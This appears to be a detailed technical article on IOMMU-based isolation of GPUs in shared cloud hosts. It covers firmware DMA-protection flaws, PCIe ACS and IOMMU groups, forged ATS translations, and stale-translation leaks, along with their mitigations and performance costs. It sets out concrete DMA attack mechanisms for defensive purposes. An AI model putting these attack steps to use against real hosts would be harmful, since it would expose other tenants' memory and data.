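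Neither article names a board or cites a survey. The statement may well be true of many desktop machines, but it doesn't describe GPU clouds well. A host that assigns GPUs to virtual machines must have the IOMMU enabled in firmware because VFIO depends on it. Current mainline Linux translates DMA addresses by default once the firmware makes an IOMMU available.

On workstations and container hosts, GPUs work without an IOMMU, so it can be off without anyone noticing. Enabling it in the BIOS is also not enough on these machines, because a host-owned GPU remains unrestricted if the kernel boots with `iommu=pt`. Lin and colleagues write that all major vendors recommend enabling the IOMMU. An operator could follow that advice, then follow Intel's network tuning guide, and end up with a shared GPU that can reach all of host memory.

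### Before the operating system takes over

The kernel's IOMMU settings have no effect until the kernel runs. Before then, the firmware initialises memory and devices, and some of those devices can perform DMA well before the operating system builds its own IOMMU tables. Pre-boot DMA protection, a firmware feature, is supposed to cover this interval. It uses the IOMMU to block DMA from devices early in boot, then signals to the operating system that the protection was active.

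The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (December 2025) describes firmware that reported that DMA protection was active when it had failed to initialise the IOMMU. On the affected boards, a malicious PCI Express card could read or change memory before the operating system loaded, and could plant code that ran before any of the system's defences started.

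Nick Peterson and Mohamed Al-Sharifi found the problem at Riot Games, where they work against cheats that use DMA cards to access a game's memory. Al-Sharifi explains that the operating system has to trust the firmware's signal, so it can't rule out that something altered memory before it started.

The flaw affects boards from four makers, each with its own vulnerability number:

| Maker | Vulnerability | Affected platforms |
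|---|---|---|
| ASUS | CVE-2025-11901 | Intel 400 to 700 series, including the workstation chipsets W480, W680 and W790 |
| GIGABYTE | CVE-2025-14302 | Intel 600 to 800 series; AMD 600 and 800 series and TRX50 |
| MSI | CVE-2025-14303 | Intel 600 and 700 series |
| ASRock | CVE-2025-14304 | Intel 500 to 800 series |

Most of these are desktop and workstation platforms, but TWCERT/CC's *ASRock, ASRockRack, ASRockInd* (2025), an advisory from Taiwan's computer emergency response team, includes boards from ASRock Rack, ASRock's server subsidiary. Supermicro, a major maker of GPU servers, said its firmware is unaffected. Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had not provided a statement when the CERT Coordination Center last revised its notice on December 22, 2025. The remedy is a firmware update, and ASUS also asks owners to set "IOMMU DMA Protection" to "Enable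 with Full Protection".

An attacker needs physical access to exploit any of the four flaws, and TWCERT/CC rates the ASRock one at 6.8 out of 10. A cloud tenant doesn't have that access, but the GPU is itself a PCI Express card that is present at every boot. If a tenant could alter its firmware in a way that survived a restart, the tenant could use the GPU to attack the host during the unprotected interval. The advisories don't describe such an attack, and it would also require a serious flaw in the GPU. The Linux boot option `efi=disable_early_pci_dma` is a partial safeguard that limits DMA before the kernel has set up the IOMMU, but it has common side effects, according to the forum thread on enabling the IOMMU.

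### How Windows isolates a GPU

Windows manages GPU isolation in Dxgkrnl, the part of its kernel that oversees graphics drivers. Microsoft introduced the feature in Windows 10 version 1803, released in 2018. The original design maps only the pages the GPU needs, and it maps them one-to-one, so their addresses stay the same as in identity mode.

Windows therefore has to keep track of every page the GPU uses. Drivers must get their memory through Dxgkrnl functions that allocate pages and map them for the GPU in one step. Microsoft's certification test scans each participating driver for seven ordinary memory functions that the driver may not call. A driver can also declare regions that the hardware or firmware has reserved. Windows checks that these regions don't overlap with memory it manages, since a driver could otherwise expose ordinary memory by wrongly declaring it reserved.

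By default, this isolation is on only for PCs that use Windows Defender Application Guard to run Edge browsing sessions in a virtualization-based container. Windows attaches the GPU to its domain only when it first creates a secure virtual machine, and until then the IOMMU doesn't restrict the GPU. Once the IOMMU is on, Windows can't turn it off.

Developers can use the `IOMMUFlags` registry value to turn on isolation shortly after the GPU starts, but this doesn't guarantee that the GPU is confined. According to Microsoft, flag 0x02 maps all physical memory into the domain, and flag 0x04, which attaches the GPU to it, works only if 0x02 is set. Flag 0x10 lets the GPU start even if Windows fails to enable the IOMMU.

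Attaching a running GPU to a domain has a hazard of its own. The switch is fast but not atomic, so the IOMMU may mistranslate a request that arrives partway through. Windows avoids this by silencing the GPU:

1. It suspends the GPU scheduler and lets active work finish.
2. It calls a driver function, `DxgkDdiBeginExclusiveAccess`. From then on, the driver must ensure that the GPU neither reads nor writes host memory.
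3. It attaches the GPU to the new domain.
4. It calls `DxgkDdiEndExclusiveAccess`, and work resumes.

Windows can stop sending work to the GPU, but it relies on the driver to keep the hardware from accessing memory. One-to-one mapping helps because any addresses the GPU already holds are still correct after the switch.

Windows 11 version 22H2 added true remapping, in which the GPU's addresses can differ from physical ones. Microsoft added it mainly because of its rule that a GPU must be able to address all physical memory, without which Windows won't start the GPU. The rule is compatible with isolation because the IOMMU can still block the GPU from most of that memory.

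At startup, Windows checks whether the GPU can address all of the installed memory and uses remapping if it can't. A GPU with 40-bit addresses can reach 1 TB, so Windows uses remapping for it in a server with 2 TB but not in a workstation with 512 GB. The GPU has to join its IOMMU domain before it accesses any memory, because any physical addresses it already held would become wrong when remapping began.

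Discrete GPUs must support remapping to pass certification for this driver generation, while for integrated GPUs it is optional. The driver's installation file declares the device compatible, and Windows then chooses between remapping, passthrough and other modes, so a certified driver is no evidence that the IOMMU is restricting the GPU.

### How to check

On Linux, an administrator can work through the possible states in order:

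1. Search the boot log for the firmware's description of the IOMMU, a table called DMAR on Intel machines and IVRS on AMD. If it is missing, the IOMMU is probably off in firmware.
2. List the directory `/sys/class/iommu/`. Entries such as `dmar0` mean that the kernel has turned the IOMMU on. Dolphin's guide stops at this check, which a host in identity mode also passes.
3. Under `/sys/kernel/iommu_groups/`, find the group whose `devices` directory contains the GPU's bus address, and read the group's `type` file.

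The `type` file contains "DMA" for translation with immediate clearing, "DMA-FQ" for translation with deferred clearing, or "identity" for no translation, which the Linux kernel's description of the file calls "Maximum performance but zero protection". The file is more reliable than the boot message "Default domain type: Translated", which gives the default for the whole machine and doesn't show whether a particular device is exempt. An administrator can change the mode by writing to the file, but must first detach the GPU from its driver, which interrupts any work on it.

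While a virtual machine is using a GPU, the file still shows the default domain, not the one VFIO built. In that case, "identity" means the GPU will be unrestricted once the host takes it back.

These checks all rely on software to report its own configuration correctly, and the firmware flaws of 2025 showed that such reports can be wrong. A logged fault is more direct evidence, because it shows that the IOMMU blocked a request from that device. On a test machine, a developer can provoke a fault by having the driver give the GPU the physical address of a page the driver has not mapped. If the GPU reads the page's contents, the IOMMU is not confining it. An empty fault log proves little by itself, since a GPU that works normally never triggers a fault.

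## Requests that reach another device without being checked

IOMMU isolation depends on every GPU request reaching the IOMMU and going through its page tables. PCI Express allows a switch, or the GPU card itself, to deliver a request to a neighbouring device without sending it through the IOMMU. It also allows a device to mark a request as already translated, in which case the IOMMU may forward it without looking up the address.

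### How a request reaches a neighbour

PCI Express connects devices in a tree. The root complex is at the top, joins the tree to the processor and main memory, and usually contains the IOMMU. Its root ports lead to devices or switches. A switch has one upstream port, towards the root complex, and several downstream ports, each leading to a device or another switch.

Every device has ranges of bus addresses through which other hardware can reach its control registers and, on a GPU, some or all of its memory. When a request arrives from a device, the switch compares the address with the ranges below its other downstream ports. If one matches, the switch can send the request down through that port. If none matches, it sends the request up towards the root complex. The switch treats the address as a bus address, although it is still an IOVA that only the IOMMU can translate.

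Suppose GPUs A and B share a switch and belong to two tenants' virtual machines. The host has placed 16 MB of GPU B's control registers at 0xa0000000. Inside tenant A's virtual machine, 0xa0001000 is an ordinary page of memory, and tenant A's driver uses it as a buffer for results. When GPU A writes to 0xa0001000, the switch matches the address to GPU B's range and sends the data to GPU B's registers. The IOMMU would have sent the write to tenant A's memory, but it never receives the request, so it doesn't log a fault.

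Kay, who wrote the original Linux support for the remedy, named two dangers, this accident and a malicious guest that deliberately targets a neighbour. A guest with an assigned GPU chooses the addresses, but it may have to search for the right range because its map of device addresses differs from the host's.

The damage depends on which neighbouring device receives the request. If it is another tenant's GPU, the attacker may be able to read or change any of its memory that is exposed on the bus, including model weights. If it is a network card or disk controller that the host operates, the exposed registers may include those that set the addresses the device reads and writes. A stray request can't reach main memory directly, because main-memory addresses match no device's range and requests for them go up to the IOMMU. But an attacker who controls a neighbour's registers could make that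 device perform DMA under the neighbour's source ID, with access to the neighbour's domain.

A card with several functions can have the same problem internally if it passes requests directly from one function to another. Giving each process a PASID doesn't help, because switches ignore PASIDs. Lu (2022) therefore made Linux enable PASIDs only when the whole path to the IOMMU forces requests upward.

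### The controls that force requests upward

Access Control Services (ACS) are optional PCI Express controls on ports and on the functions of a multi-function device. PCI-SIG's *PCI Express Access Control Services (ACS)* (2005), from the industry body that maintains the standard, defines seven of them, of which six matter here:

| Control | What a port does when software turns it on |
|---|---|
| Source validation | rejects a request if the sender's bus number is not among the buses below the port |
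| Request redirect | sends a request meant for a neighbour up towards the root complex |
| Completion redirect | sends replies to neighbours' reads up the same way, unless they are marked as safe to reorder |
| Upstream forwarding | sends a request further up when it came from below and its address leads back down through the same port |
| Direct translated peer-to-peer | sends a request marked as translated straight to the neighbour, whatever the redirect setting |
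| Translation blocking | rejects any memory request that is marked as translated or asks for a translation |

Linux treats a device as isolated only if the first four are in force.

Source validation stops a device from using the requester ID of a device elsewhere in the tree. It checks only the bus number, so it can't detect one virtual function using the ID of another on the same bus.

Request redirect is the main protection against unchecked requests. In the example, it would make the switch send GPU A's write up to the root complex, where the IOMMU would translate 0xa0001000 and deliver the data to A's memory. At a root port, redirected requests go to validation logic that either sends them back to the neighbour or blocks them. PCI-SIG lets the chipset's maker decide how the logic chooses.

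Completion redirect keeps messages in order. Suppose GPU A writes data to a network card, and the card then reads a "ready" flag from the GPU. Without completion redirect, the write can go through the root complex while the reply to the read goes directly to the card, so the flag can arrive before the data.

All these controls are off by default. Linux sets them at boot if an IOMMU driver is present and doesn't change them afterwards, as NVIDIA kernel engineer Jason Gunthorpe explained in *Disable ACS SV capability for the broken IDT switches* (2026). Ports don't always properly implement the controls they advertise. That patch, for example, concerns switches with faulty source validation. ACS also has no effect on GPU-to-GPU links outside PCI Express.

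### IOMMU groups

Linux uses these settings to work out the IOMMU groups, the smallest sets of devices that it can isolate from one another. By the rules in Red Hat's *A Deep-dive into IOMMU Groups*, two devices belong in the same group if either of the following is true:

- The IOMMU can't tell their requests apart. For example, devices on an old-style PCI bus may all appear under the source ID of the bridge that connects them.
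- One can send an untranslated request to the other without the IOMMU's involvement.

The second relation needs to hold in only one direction. It is also transitive, so if A can reach B and B can reach C, all three share a group. VFIO won't let a virtual machine use a GPU while an ordinary host driver still operates another device in the GPU's group, although switches and root ports are exempt from this rule.

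Take two GPUs and a network card under one switch:

- root port 00:01.0
  - switch, upstream port 01:00.0
    - downstream port 02:00.0, leading to GPU A at 03:00.0
    - downstream port 02:01.0, leading to GPU B at 04:00.0
    - downstream port 02:02.0, leading to the network card at 05:00.0

When ACS is enabled everywhere, each downstream port sends its device's requests up to the root port, which forwards them to the IOMMU, so no device can reach another directly. Each of the three devices gets its own IOMMU group, and the host can assign each one to a different tenant.

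**If the switch lacks ACS**, GPU A, GPU B and the network card can all reach one another, so they belong in one group with the downstream ports. The grouping is the same if only GPU A's port lacks ACS. A port's ACS controls limit where its own device can send requests but don't block requests from other devices, so GPU A could still write to GPU B's registers, although B could not write to A's.

**Only the root port lacks ACS.** The switch sends GPU A's request for GPU B up to the root port, but the request's address leads back down through that same port. PCI-SIG doesn't define what happens next unless the port supports upstream forwarding. The root port might send the request back down before the IOMMU has checked it, so Linux has put everything below such a port in one group.

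Williamson (2017), in *vfio, xeon e3s, acs, & gpus -- oh my!*, explained this last case to a user with two GTX 1070 cards in a machine with a Xeon E3 processor. Both GPUs and their two audio functions were in group 1. The user asked whether a motherboard with an ACS-capable switch would separate them. Williamson, who developed VFIO at Red Hat, replied that it would not, because the processor's root ports lacked ACS, unlike those of the larger Xeon E5.

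Gunthorpe later proposed a more lenient rule for root ports in *Fix incorrect iommu_groups with PCIe ACS* (2025). He argues that a root port with no ACS capability probably has no internal path for turning requests around, and that Linux should treat it as isolating. If the port has the capability but the controls are off, everything below it would still share a group. He acknowledges that the standard doesn't specify root port behavior in enough detail. For a server with several tenants, a root port with working ACS is safer because its isolation doesn't depend on how the chipset maker handled what the standard leaves open.

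### When the reported groups are wrong

Gunthorpe's patches were mainly meant to fix an error in the opposite direction. When ACS was off on a switch's downstream ports, Linux still put each device below them in a separate group. VFIO would then have let the host give GPU A to one tenant and GPU B to another, even though A could write to B's registers. Gunthorpe called this "a serious failure for the VFIO security model".

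The bug arose because Linux gave each device the group of the downstream port above it, without checking whether neighbouring ports could send traffic to one another. Gunthorpe suspects that the bug survived because few people use the boot options that turn ACS off for chosen devices. GPU servers are a likely exception, because ACS slows traffic between GPUs by redirecting it. Until a server runs a corrected kernel, its administrator should check each port's ACS settings (which `lspci -vvv` prints on a line labelled `ACSCtl`) as well as the list of groups.

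Groups that are too large cause visible failures instead. A regression report from April 2026 describes servers where a change to the timing of ACS setup cut the number of groups from about 90 to about 60. Some devices meant for a virtual machine then shared a group with devices that were not, so the virtual machine would not start. This kind of failure does not give any tenant additional access.

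It also tempts people to make the groups smaller with the "ACS override", a patch outside the standard kernel. The patch lets a user tell Linux, on the boot command line, to assume that chosen devices support ACS. Williamson (2013), in *VFIO device groups and libvirt*, described it as a way to opt in to the risk of assigning devices without ACS.

The override changes only what the kernel assumes. In the example where the switch lacks ACS, it would make Linux report three groups instead of one, and VFIO would accept three different owners. But the switch has no redirect control to turn on, so it would still deliver GPU A's write to GPU B.

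Gaps in isolation may be very hard to trigger and even harder to trace, as Red Hat's *IOMMU Strategies and Use Cases* points out in response to the usual defence of the override, that earlier software worked without enforcing groups. A machine can run for years without its guest addresses colliding with a neighbouring device's range, but a tenant could still look for a collision deliberately. Someone who owns all the virtual machines on a home server may reasonably accept that risk, whereas a cloud operator would be accepting it on behalf of customers who don't know about it.

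Some devices isolate their ports or functions but lack the ACS registers to report it. If the manufacturer confirms the isolation, kernel developers can add an exception for that model, called a quirk, so that the kernel can split the group. The override can produce the same list of groups, but without evidence that the hardware isolates the devices. Moving a card to a slot under a different root port can also split a group.

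### How ATS works

Even with ACS on at every port, the IOMMU may not look up every address. Address Translation Services let a device keep its own cache of translations, which saves the IOMMU from repeating the work. PCI-SIG reserves a two-bit field in each memory request for this purpose: 00 means untranslated, 01 means a request for a translation, and 10 means translated. For a GPU that needs to read a buffer, the process is:

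1. The GPU sends the buffer's IOVA to the IOMMU in a translation request.
2. The IOMMU finds the GPU's domain, walks the page tables and returns the physical address and the permissions.
3. The GPU stores the answer in its cache.
4. The GPU sends its read with the physical address and sets the field to 10.
5. The IOMMU accepts the address as physical and forwards the read without another walk.
6. When the host later removes the mapping, it tells the GPU to discard the cached translation and waits for confirmation.

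In step 5, the IOMMU has no record of which addresses it supplied in step 2. It relies on the GPU to use only those addresses, stay within the permissions and discard old entries when instructed to. If the GPU puts 10 on an address the IOMMU did not supply, the read can go to any physical memory on the host.

ATS can also let devices reach each other directly despite request redirect. When direct translated peer-to-peer is enabled, a switch sends translated requests straight to their target, on the assumption that the IOMMU has already approved the address. That is reasonable for a device that follows the protocol, but a malicious device can mark an unapproved address as translated and bypass request redirect.

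### Forged translations and the first fixes

Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues tested this trust in *Thunderclap* (2019) with a network card they had built from a programmable chip, which let them control every request it sent. The IOMMU on their Linux test machine gave the card no access to memory when it didn't advertise ATS. Once they made the card advertise ATS, Linux enabled the feature, and the card gained unrestricted access to memory by marking its requests as translated. ACS translation blocking could have stopped this, but it was off.

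The attack needed a machine that supported ATS, and of the machines tested, only the server and a Dell laptop did. It didn't work on FreeBSD or macOS because they didn't use ATS. *Struck by a Thunderbolt* (2019), the research team's summary on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, ranks the Linux bypass as the worst of the team's findings.

Linux's first response, *Do not enable ATS for untrusted devices* (2018), was to leave ATS off for devices marked as untrusted, chiefly those behind external ports. *Disable ATS support on untrusted devices* (Lu, 2019) explained that the kernel still set up the IOMMU to accept translated requests from any device that advertised ATS, so a malicious device could send them even with ATS off. Lu's patch made the IOMMU block them.

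The check has to be in hardware that the attacker doesn't control, such as the IOMMU or a switch port, where a block works whatever the device does. An ATS setting on the device itself works only if the device follows it.

Tiemann and colleagues include ATS abuse among attacks whose root cause was a misconfigured IOMMU or a software vulnerability. This fits *Thunderclap*, where Linux enabled ATS for any device that advertised support for it, but it fits less well when an operator enables ATS on purpose for a GPU. In that case the IOMMU is configured correctly and is designed to accept the GPU's translated addresses without checking them.

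### Whether a data-centre GPU deserves the trust

Linux's fixes don't cover a GPU in an internal slot. The case for trusting a server GPU is that its operator bought it from a known manufacturer, whose hardware and firmware decide how to mark each request. A tenant can run programs on the GPU and, with device assignment, write its page tables, but that is different from composing raw PCI Express requests, as Markettos and colleagues could with their card. If the GPU marks only addresses that the IOMMU returned, a false entry in its page tables just causes a translation to fail.

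This is a good argument against an ordinary tenant, but it depends on the tenant never gaining control of the GPU's firmware or translation circuits. Markettos and colleagues regard compromised firmware in existing internal devices as the main way to attack PCI Express. One of their scenarios is a server network card whose firmware someone altered at the factory or in the supply chain. A rented GPU passes from customer to customer, so a tenant who changed its firmware could attack the next customer.

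A GPU can also fail without being malicious. *Quarantine device upon ATC invalidation timeout* (Chen, 2026) describes devices that stop responding when an Arm host instructs them to discard cached translations. The driver ignored the timeout, which could silently corrupt data. Chen, an NVIDIA engineer, proposed cutting such devices off until they recover. A hardware error that corrupts a cached physical address would also be dangerous, because the IOMMU no longer checks that address against the GPU's domain.

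The kernel's trust flag depends on where a device is attached and reflects none of this. In a discussion to which Gunthorpe (2026) replied, kernel developer Dan Williams called the flag a "less than perfect legacy way" of acknowledging ATS security problems.

An operator can turn ATS off for the whole machine with the boot option `pci=noats`, but some newer hardware needs it. Compute Express Link (CXL) is an interconnect that runs over PCI Express wiring, and its CXL.cache protocol lets a device hold copies of host memory that stay consistent with the processor's caches. CXL.cache works only with physical addresses, which a device gets through ATS. *Allow ATS to be always on for pre-CXL devices* (Chen, 2026) reports that some NVIDIA GPUs and network cards also need ATS, even though they don't implement CXL.

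Chen's patches would keep ATS on for all these devices, including when the IOMMU is in identity mode. In the thread *Allow ATS to be always on for CXL.cache capable devices* (2026), Gunthorpe argued that Linux should err towards enabling ATS, because a device that needs it fails without it. Intel's Tian (2026) passed on Williams's concern that administrators should have their own switch, in case they value security above function. Williams also thought CXL increased the danger by giving an attacker a new way to extract data from processor caches. Gunthorpe disagreed, arguing that a device is equally dangerous over ordinary PCI Express if the IOMMU doesn't block its translated requests.

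If Gunthorpe is right about that, the danger extends beyond future CXL hardware to any GPU that uses ATS. Tenant separation on such a GPU depends on the GPU as well as the IOMMU, and the second premise holds only as long as the GPU behaves correctly. *CXL Cache (safe) support*, a 2025 Linux Plumbers Conference slide deck, treats an assigned device as untrusted, concludes that ATS is not enough to make it safe, and recommends that Linux not let virtual machines use CXL.cache for now.

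## Mappings that are too wide or outlive their use, and the cost of tightening them

Even when every request goes through the IOMMU's page tables, the IOMMU enforces only the mappings they contain. The third premise is that the tables map the right pages, and only while the GPU needs them. Markettos and colleagues distinguish spatial failures, where a device can reach more memory than the driver meant to share, from temporal failures, where it can still reach a buffer after the driver has taken the buffer back. Operating systems tolerate some of both because preventing them slows data transfers.

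### Data that shares a page with a buffer

The IOMMU grants access in whole pages, usually of 4 KB, but drivers use buffers of many sizes. When a driver maps a buffer that doesn't fill its page, the device also gains access to the rest of the page, which may hold unrelated data. This is called sub-page exposure. For example, an ordinary network packet takes up at most 1,500 bytes, so mapping its buffer exposes about 2.6 KB more.

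Markuze, Morrison and Tsafrir (2016), in *True IOMMU Protection from DMA Attacks*, point out that DMA buffers usually come from the kernel's general memory allocator, which puts unrelated objects on the same page. Giving each buffer its own pages would fix this, but they expect it to be difficult. Many buffers originate outside drivers, so developers would have to examine every kernel allocation that might end up in a DMA transfer. Small buffers would also waste most of each page.

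Two devices can also end up with buffers on the same page. If a disk controller uses the first half and a network card uses the second, each can read the other's data even though they have separate domains.

This exposure rarely matters between virtual machines, because a hypervisor allocates memory in whole pages, so the boundary between two tenants falls at a page edge. It matters more on a container host, where the GPU driver maps buffers from the same kernel memory everything else uses.

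### What Thunderclap found in open mappings

In *Thunderclap* (2019), a custom network card bypassed the IOMMU by forging translated requests. The study also showed how much a device can do with the pages a driver maps for it. For the attacks that used mapped pages, the card ran a software model of a real Intel network adapter, so the operating system loaded the normal driver, which mapped buffers for the card as usual.

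macOS used one set of page tables for all devices and kept its network buffers mapped from startup onwards. The card could therefore read unencrypted VPN traffic that the computer was sending through a different network adapter. Each 256-byte network buffer also held the kernel's own bookkeeping, which could include a pointer to the function that frees the buffer. The card overwrote this pointer and made the kernel open a command prompt with full privileges. Apple's fix in version 10.12.4 scrambles the pointers with a secret value and moves some of the bookkeeping to memory that devices can't reach, although a malicious card can still crash the kernel.

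FreeBSD gave each device its own page tables, but its network buffers contained the same kind of pointer, and a similar attack worked.

Linux kept these pointers on separate, unmapped pages, but its 2 KB receive buffers shared pages with other kernel data. Markettos and colleagues found that one page held a table of functions for rewriting network addresses, which the card could have changed to divert traffic. When they made the card stop reporting that it had finished with its buffers, Linux left the mappings open. The card then read the other half of each page as the kernel reused it for its stacks, messages between local programs and unencrypted VPN data. Faster invalidation can't prevent this attack, because the driver never unmaps the buffer.

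All these attacks used a malicious device, so a GPU tenant would have to corrupt the GPU's page tables or firmware before repeating the attacks.

### Strict and deferred invalidation

When a driver unmaps a buffer, the IOTLB may still hold the translation. In strict mode, the kernel tells the IOMMU to discard the cached copy and waits for it to finish. In deferred mode, the kernel queues the request and continues.

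Rajapaksha, Delshadtehrani and colleagues (2024) report in *IOMMU Deferred Invalidation Vulnerability* that Linux 6.4 flushes all of a domain's cached translations when one processor core's queue exceeds 256 requests or after 10 milliseconds, whichever comes first. They also measured how long the IOMMU takes to process one invalidation. It averaged 2,548 processor cycles on an Intel Xeon Silver 4314 and 6,968 on an AMD EPYC 7402P, or about 1.1 and 2.5 microseconds at the processors' rated speeds. The slowest invalidations took more than 10 microseconds on both.

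With the Intel figure, the two modes compare as follows:

| Time after the driver unmaps the buffer | Strict mode | Deferred mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the kernel removes the entry and sends an invalidation | the kernel removes the entry and queues an invalidation |
| less than 1 µs | the kernel waits | the kernel may give the page to a new owner, while the device can still reach it |
| about 1.1 µs | the IOMMU has discarded the translation, and the kernel may reuse the page | the device can still reach the page |
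| 10 ms at most | no change | the kernel flushes the domain's translations, and access ends |

The window is often much shorter on a busy device. A network card that receives 1.7 million packets a second, roughly the rate Markuze and colleagues give for one 40 Gb/s card, could fill a queue of 256 requests in about 150 microseconds. A GPU driver that unmaps only a few buffers a second would never fill the queue, so the old translations could last the full 10 milliseconds, long enough for a device to transfer 250 MB at 25 GB/s.

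Access can end sooner if other translations evict the old one from the IOTLB, because the IOMMU then has to walk the page tables on the next request and finds no entry. A malicious device can make eviction less likely by using the translation repeatedly.

Researchers have disagreed about how much the window matters. In *Utilizing the IOMMU Scalably*, Peleg, Morrison and colleagues (2015) called deferred invalidation a pragmatic trade-off because the kernel rarely reuses a page right after the driver unmaps it. A year later, Markuze and colleagues reported that a bug in their own code had overwritten buffers within 10 microseconds of unmapping, which could crash Linux. They left a deliberate attack to future work.

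### Reading a disk's data through a network card

Rajapaksha and colleagues built that attack in QEMU, which emulates a whole computer. The emulated machine ran Linux 6.4 in deferred mode, with a malicious network card and an ordinary disk controller in separate IOMMU domains. They filled the disk with the value 0xc0fecafe so they could recognise its data, and kept both devices busy with standard benchmarks.

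The card remembered the IOVAs of buffers it had legitimately read. After each normal read, it tried one of these old addresses at random and dropped any that failed. In the example they trace, the attack took four steps:

1. The network driver mapped physical page 0xe670000 at IOVA 0xff528000, and the card read its buffer there.
2. The driver unmapped and freed the page, but the IOTLB kept the translation.
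3. The kernel gave the same page to the disk controller, at IOVA 0xbfe9d000, and the disk controller wrote data to it.
4. The card read 0xff528000 again and received the disk's data.

The card repeatedly recovered the marker value. Some leaks came from sub-page exposure and others from deferred invalidation. Traces confirmed that the kernel often reassigned the card's pages to the disk before the invalidation took place. This is good evidence against the assumption that quick reuse is rare, at least on a machine with only 1 GB of memory and two busy devices.

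The attack hasn't been shown on physical hardware. QEMU's IOTLB has 1,024 entries, and a real one may have as few as 32, so old translations would disappear sooner unless the card kept using them.

The card's attack relied on its own stale translation, so the disk controller's invalidation mode made no difference. To guard against a compromised GPU, an operator therefore needs strict mode for the GPU's domain but not for every other device. On Linux, strict mode is the "DMA" setting, rather than "DMA-FQ", in the `type` file of the GPU's IOMMU group.

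With device assignment, the virtual machine's shutdown is the critical moment, because the host must clear the cached translations before it gives the memory to another tenant.

Strict mode also depends on correct invalidation code, which developers are still revising. For example, the IOMMU update for Linux kernel 7.0 changes how AMD's driver handles concurrent invalidations.

### A hardware switch for stale translations

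Rajapaksha and colleagues propose a way to block stale translations without waiting for a full invalidation. Each IOTLB entry gets one extra bit, which starts at 1. When the kernel unmaps a buffer, it writes the IOVA and the device's source ID to a new IOMMU register. The hardware looks for a matching entry and sets its bit to 0. If the device tries to use that entry again, the IOMMU returns an error. The kernel still clears the entries later in batches.

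The design should be faster than strict invalidation because it changes only one cache entry. A normal invalidation also has to fetch a command from main memory and clear related entries from up to three other caches, which hold intermediate steps of the page-table walk.

They tested the design in QEMU with a modified Linux kernel:

| Configuration | Network throughput in the emulator |
|---|---|
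| No IOMMU | 5.52 Gb/s |
| Deferred | 4.73 Gb/s |
| Proposed hardware | 3.95 Gb/s |
| Strict | 3.51 Gb/s |

The proposal was 12.7% faster than strict mode but about 16% slower than deferred mode. It stopped the leaks caused by deferred invalidation in all five test runs. Leaks through shared pages continued until the researchers added bounce buffers.

The speed figures come from an emulator, so they are only a rough guide to real hardware. Deferred mode was as fast as no IOMMU on the physical machine but 14% slower in the emulator, although Rajapaksha and colleagues argue that the emulator's modes follow roughly the same trend as the physical machine's. The design also wouldn't stop a GPU that uses ATS from reusing an old translation in its own cache.

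### Copying through fixed buffers

Markuze and colleagues avoid invalidation altogether by giving each device a pool of permanently mapped buffers that hold only that device's data. The kernel copies data into these buffers before the device reads it and out of them after the device writes it. The device never has access to the original memory, so sub-page exposure and stale translations cannot reveal any other data.

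For small buffers, making an extra copy takes less time than invalidation. On one processor core, copying a 1,500-byte packet took 0.11 microseconds, while invalidating its translation took 0.61. The difference was much greater with 16 cores because they had to take turns sending commands to the IOMMU. In strict mode, they spent about 70 microseconds per received packet waiting.

Copying loses its advantage as buffers grow. Copying 64 KB took 4.65 microseconds, about as long as the IOMMU work it replaced, and pushed useful data out of the processor's fastest cache. At that speed, copying the 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model would occupy one core for about ten seconds. For large buffers, Markuze and colleagues suggest copying only the partial pages at the beginning and end and mapping the whole pages in between, but they didn't implement this.

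The copies also need buffers, which took up 160 MB of memory in their tests and could have grown to about 2.1 GB under the limits they set. Their follow-up, *DAMN* (Markuze, Smolyar and colleagues, 2018), avoids the extra copy, but only for network traffic.

After *Thunderclap*, Linux added bounce buffers for untrusted devices, a category that normally excludes GPUs in internal slots.

### How much memory the IOTLB covers

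Invalidation costs time when mappings change. IOTLB misses cost time even if the mappings never change.

Intel doesn't publish the size of its IOTLB. *User Space Network Drivers* (2019) cites an experiment that put it at 64 entries, compared with 4,096 in the processor's own translation cache. The amount of memory the IOTLB can cover at once, its reach, is the number of entries multiplied by the page size:

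| Page size | Reach with 64 entries | Pages needed for 140 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 256 KB | about 34 million |
| 2 MB | 128 MB | about 67,000 |

A GPU that reads a large buffer from start to finish needs a new translation each time it reaches a new page. At 25 GB/s, this happens every 0.16 microseconds with 4 KB pages and every 84 microseconds with 2 MB pages.

A slide deck from Netdev, a Linux networking conference, gives a simple formula for the effect on speed. The hardware can have only a limited amount of data in transit at once, so the maximum throughput is

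B = buffer size / (T_mem + T_IOMMU),

where T_mem is the time a transfer takes without the IOMMU and T_IOMMU is the time translation adds. Suppose the buffer holds 16 KB and a transfer takes 400 nanoseconds. The limit is then about 41 GB/s. If translation adds an average of 400 nanoseconds, the limit falls to about 20 GB/s, which is too slow for a 200 Gb/s link (25 GB/s).

*User Space Network Drivers* measured how page size changes the IOMMU's effect on a network driver that runs as an ordinary program. With 4 KB pages, the IOMMU reduced performance by 62% when the driver handled small packets in batches of 32. With 2 MB pages, it had no measurable effect.

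Flushing the IOTLB also causes later misses, because a global flush discards translations that are still valid and devices have to look them up again. *PiBooster* (Zhang and Cheng, 2019) describes this problem on the Xen hypervisor, where routine changes to a guest's page tables triggered extra flushes that could slow every device.

Devices that share an IOMMU compete for its translation cache, the IOTLB. According to *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (2025), the centralised IOTLBs in Intel's and AMD's designs can become bottlenecks under heavy traffic, while some Arm designs distribute the cache among devices. Tiemann and colleagues showed that sharing is also a security risk, because timing differences in the IOTLB can leak information about another device's activity.

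### Measured costs on network cards

Most published measurements come from network cards, which map and unmap small buffers very often. Peleg and colleagues tested a Broadcom 10 Gb/s card in a 16-core server that was answering 270 streams of tiny requests. With fixed mappings, the IOMMU had almost no effect on performance. In deferred mode, a version of Linux with an earlier performance fix reached only 23% of its throughput without an IOMMU, mainly because the cores were waiting for shared locks. Peleg and colleagues gave each core its own queue of invalidations and changed how the kernel assigned IOVAs, which raised the figure to 93% or more. These changes didn't help in strict mode, where throughput stayed at about one-sixth of the level without an IOMMU.

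The table puts this result beside two later ones. The final column gives throughput relative to the same system without an IOMMU.

| Test | Network card | IOMMU mode | Relative throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and colleagues, small requests | Broadcom, 10 Gb/s | deferred, improved | 93–94% |
| | | strict | about 17% |
| Markuze and colleagues, receiving on 16 cores | Intel, 40 Gb/s | deferred, improved | about 100% |
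| | | copying | about 100%, with up to 60% more processor use |
| | | strict | about 20% |
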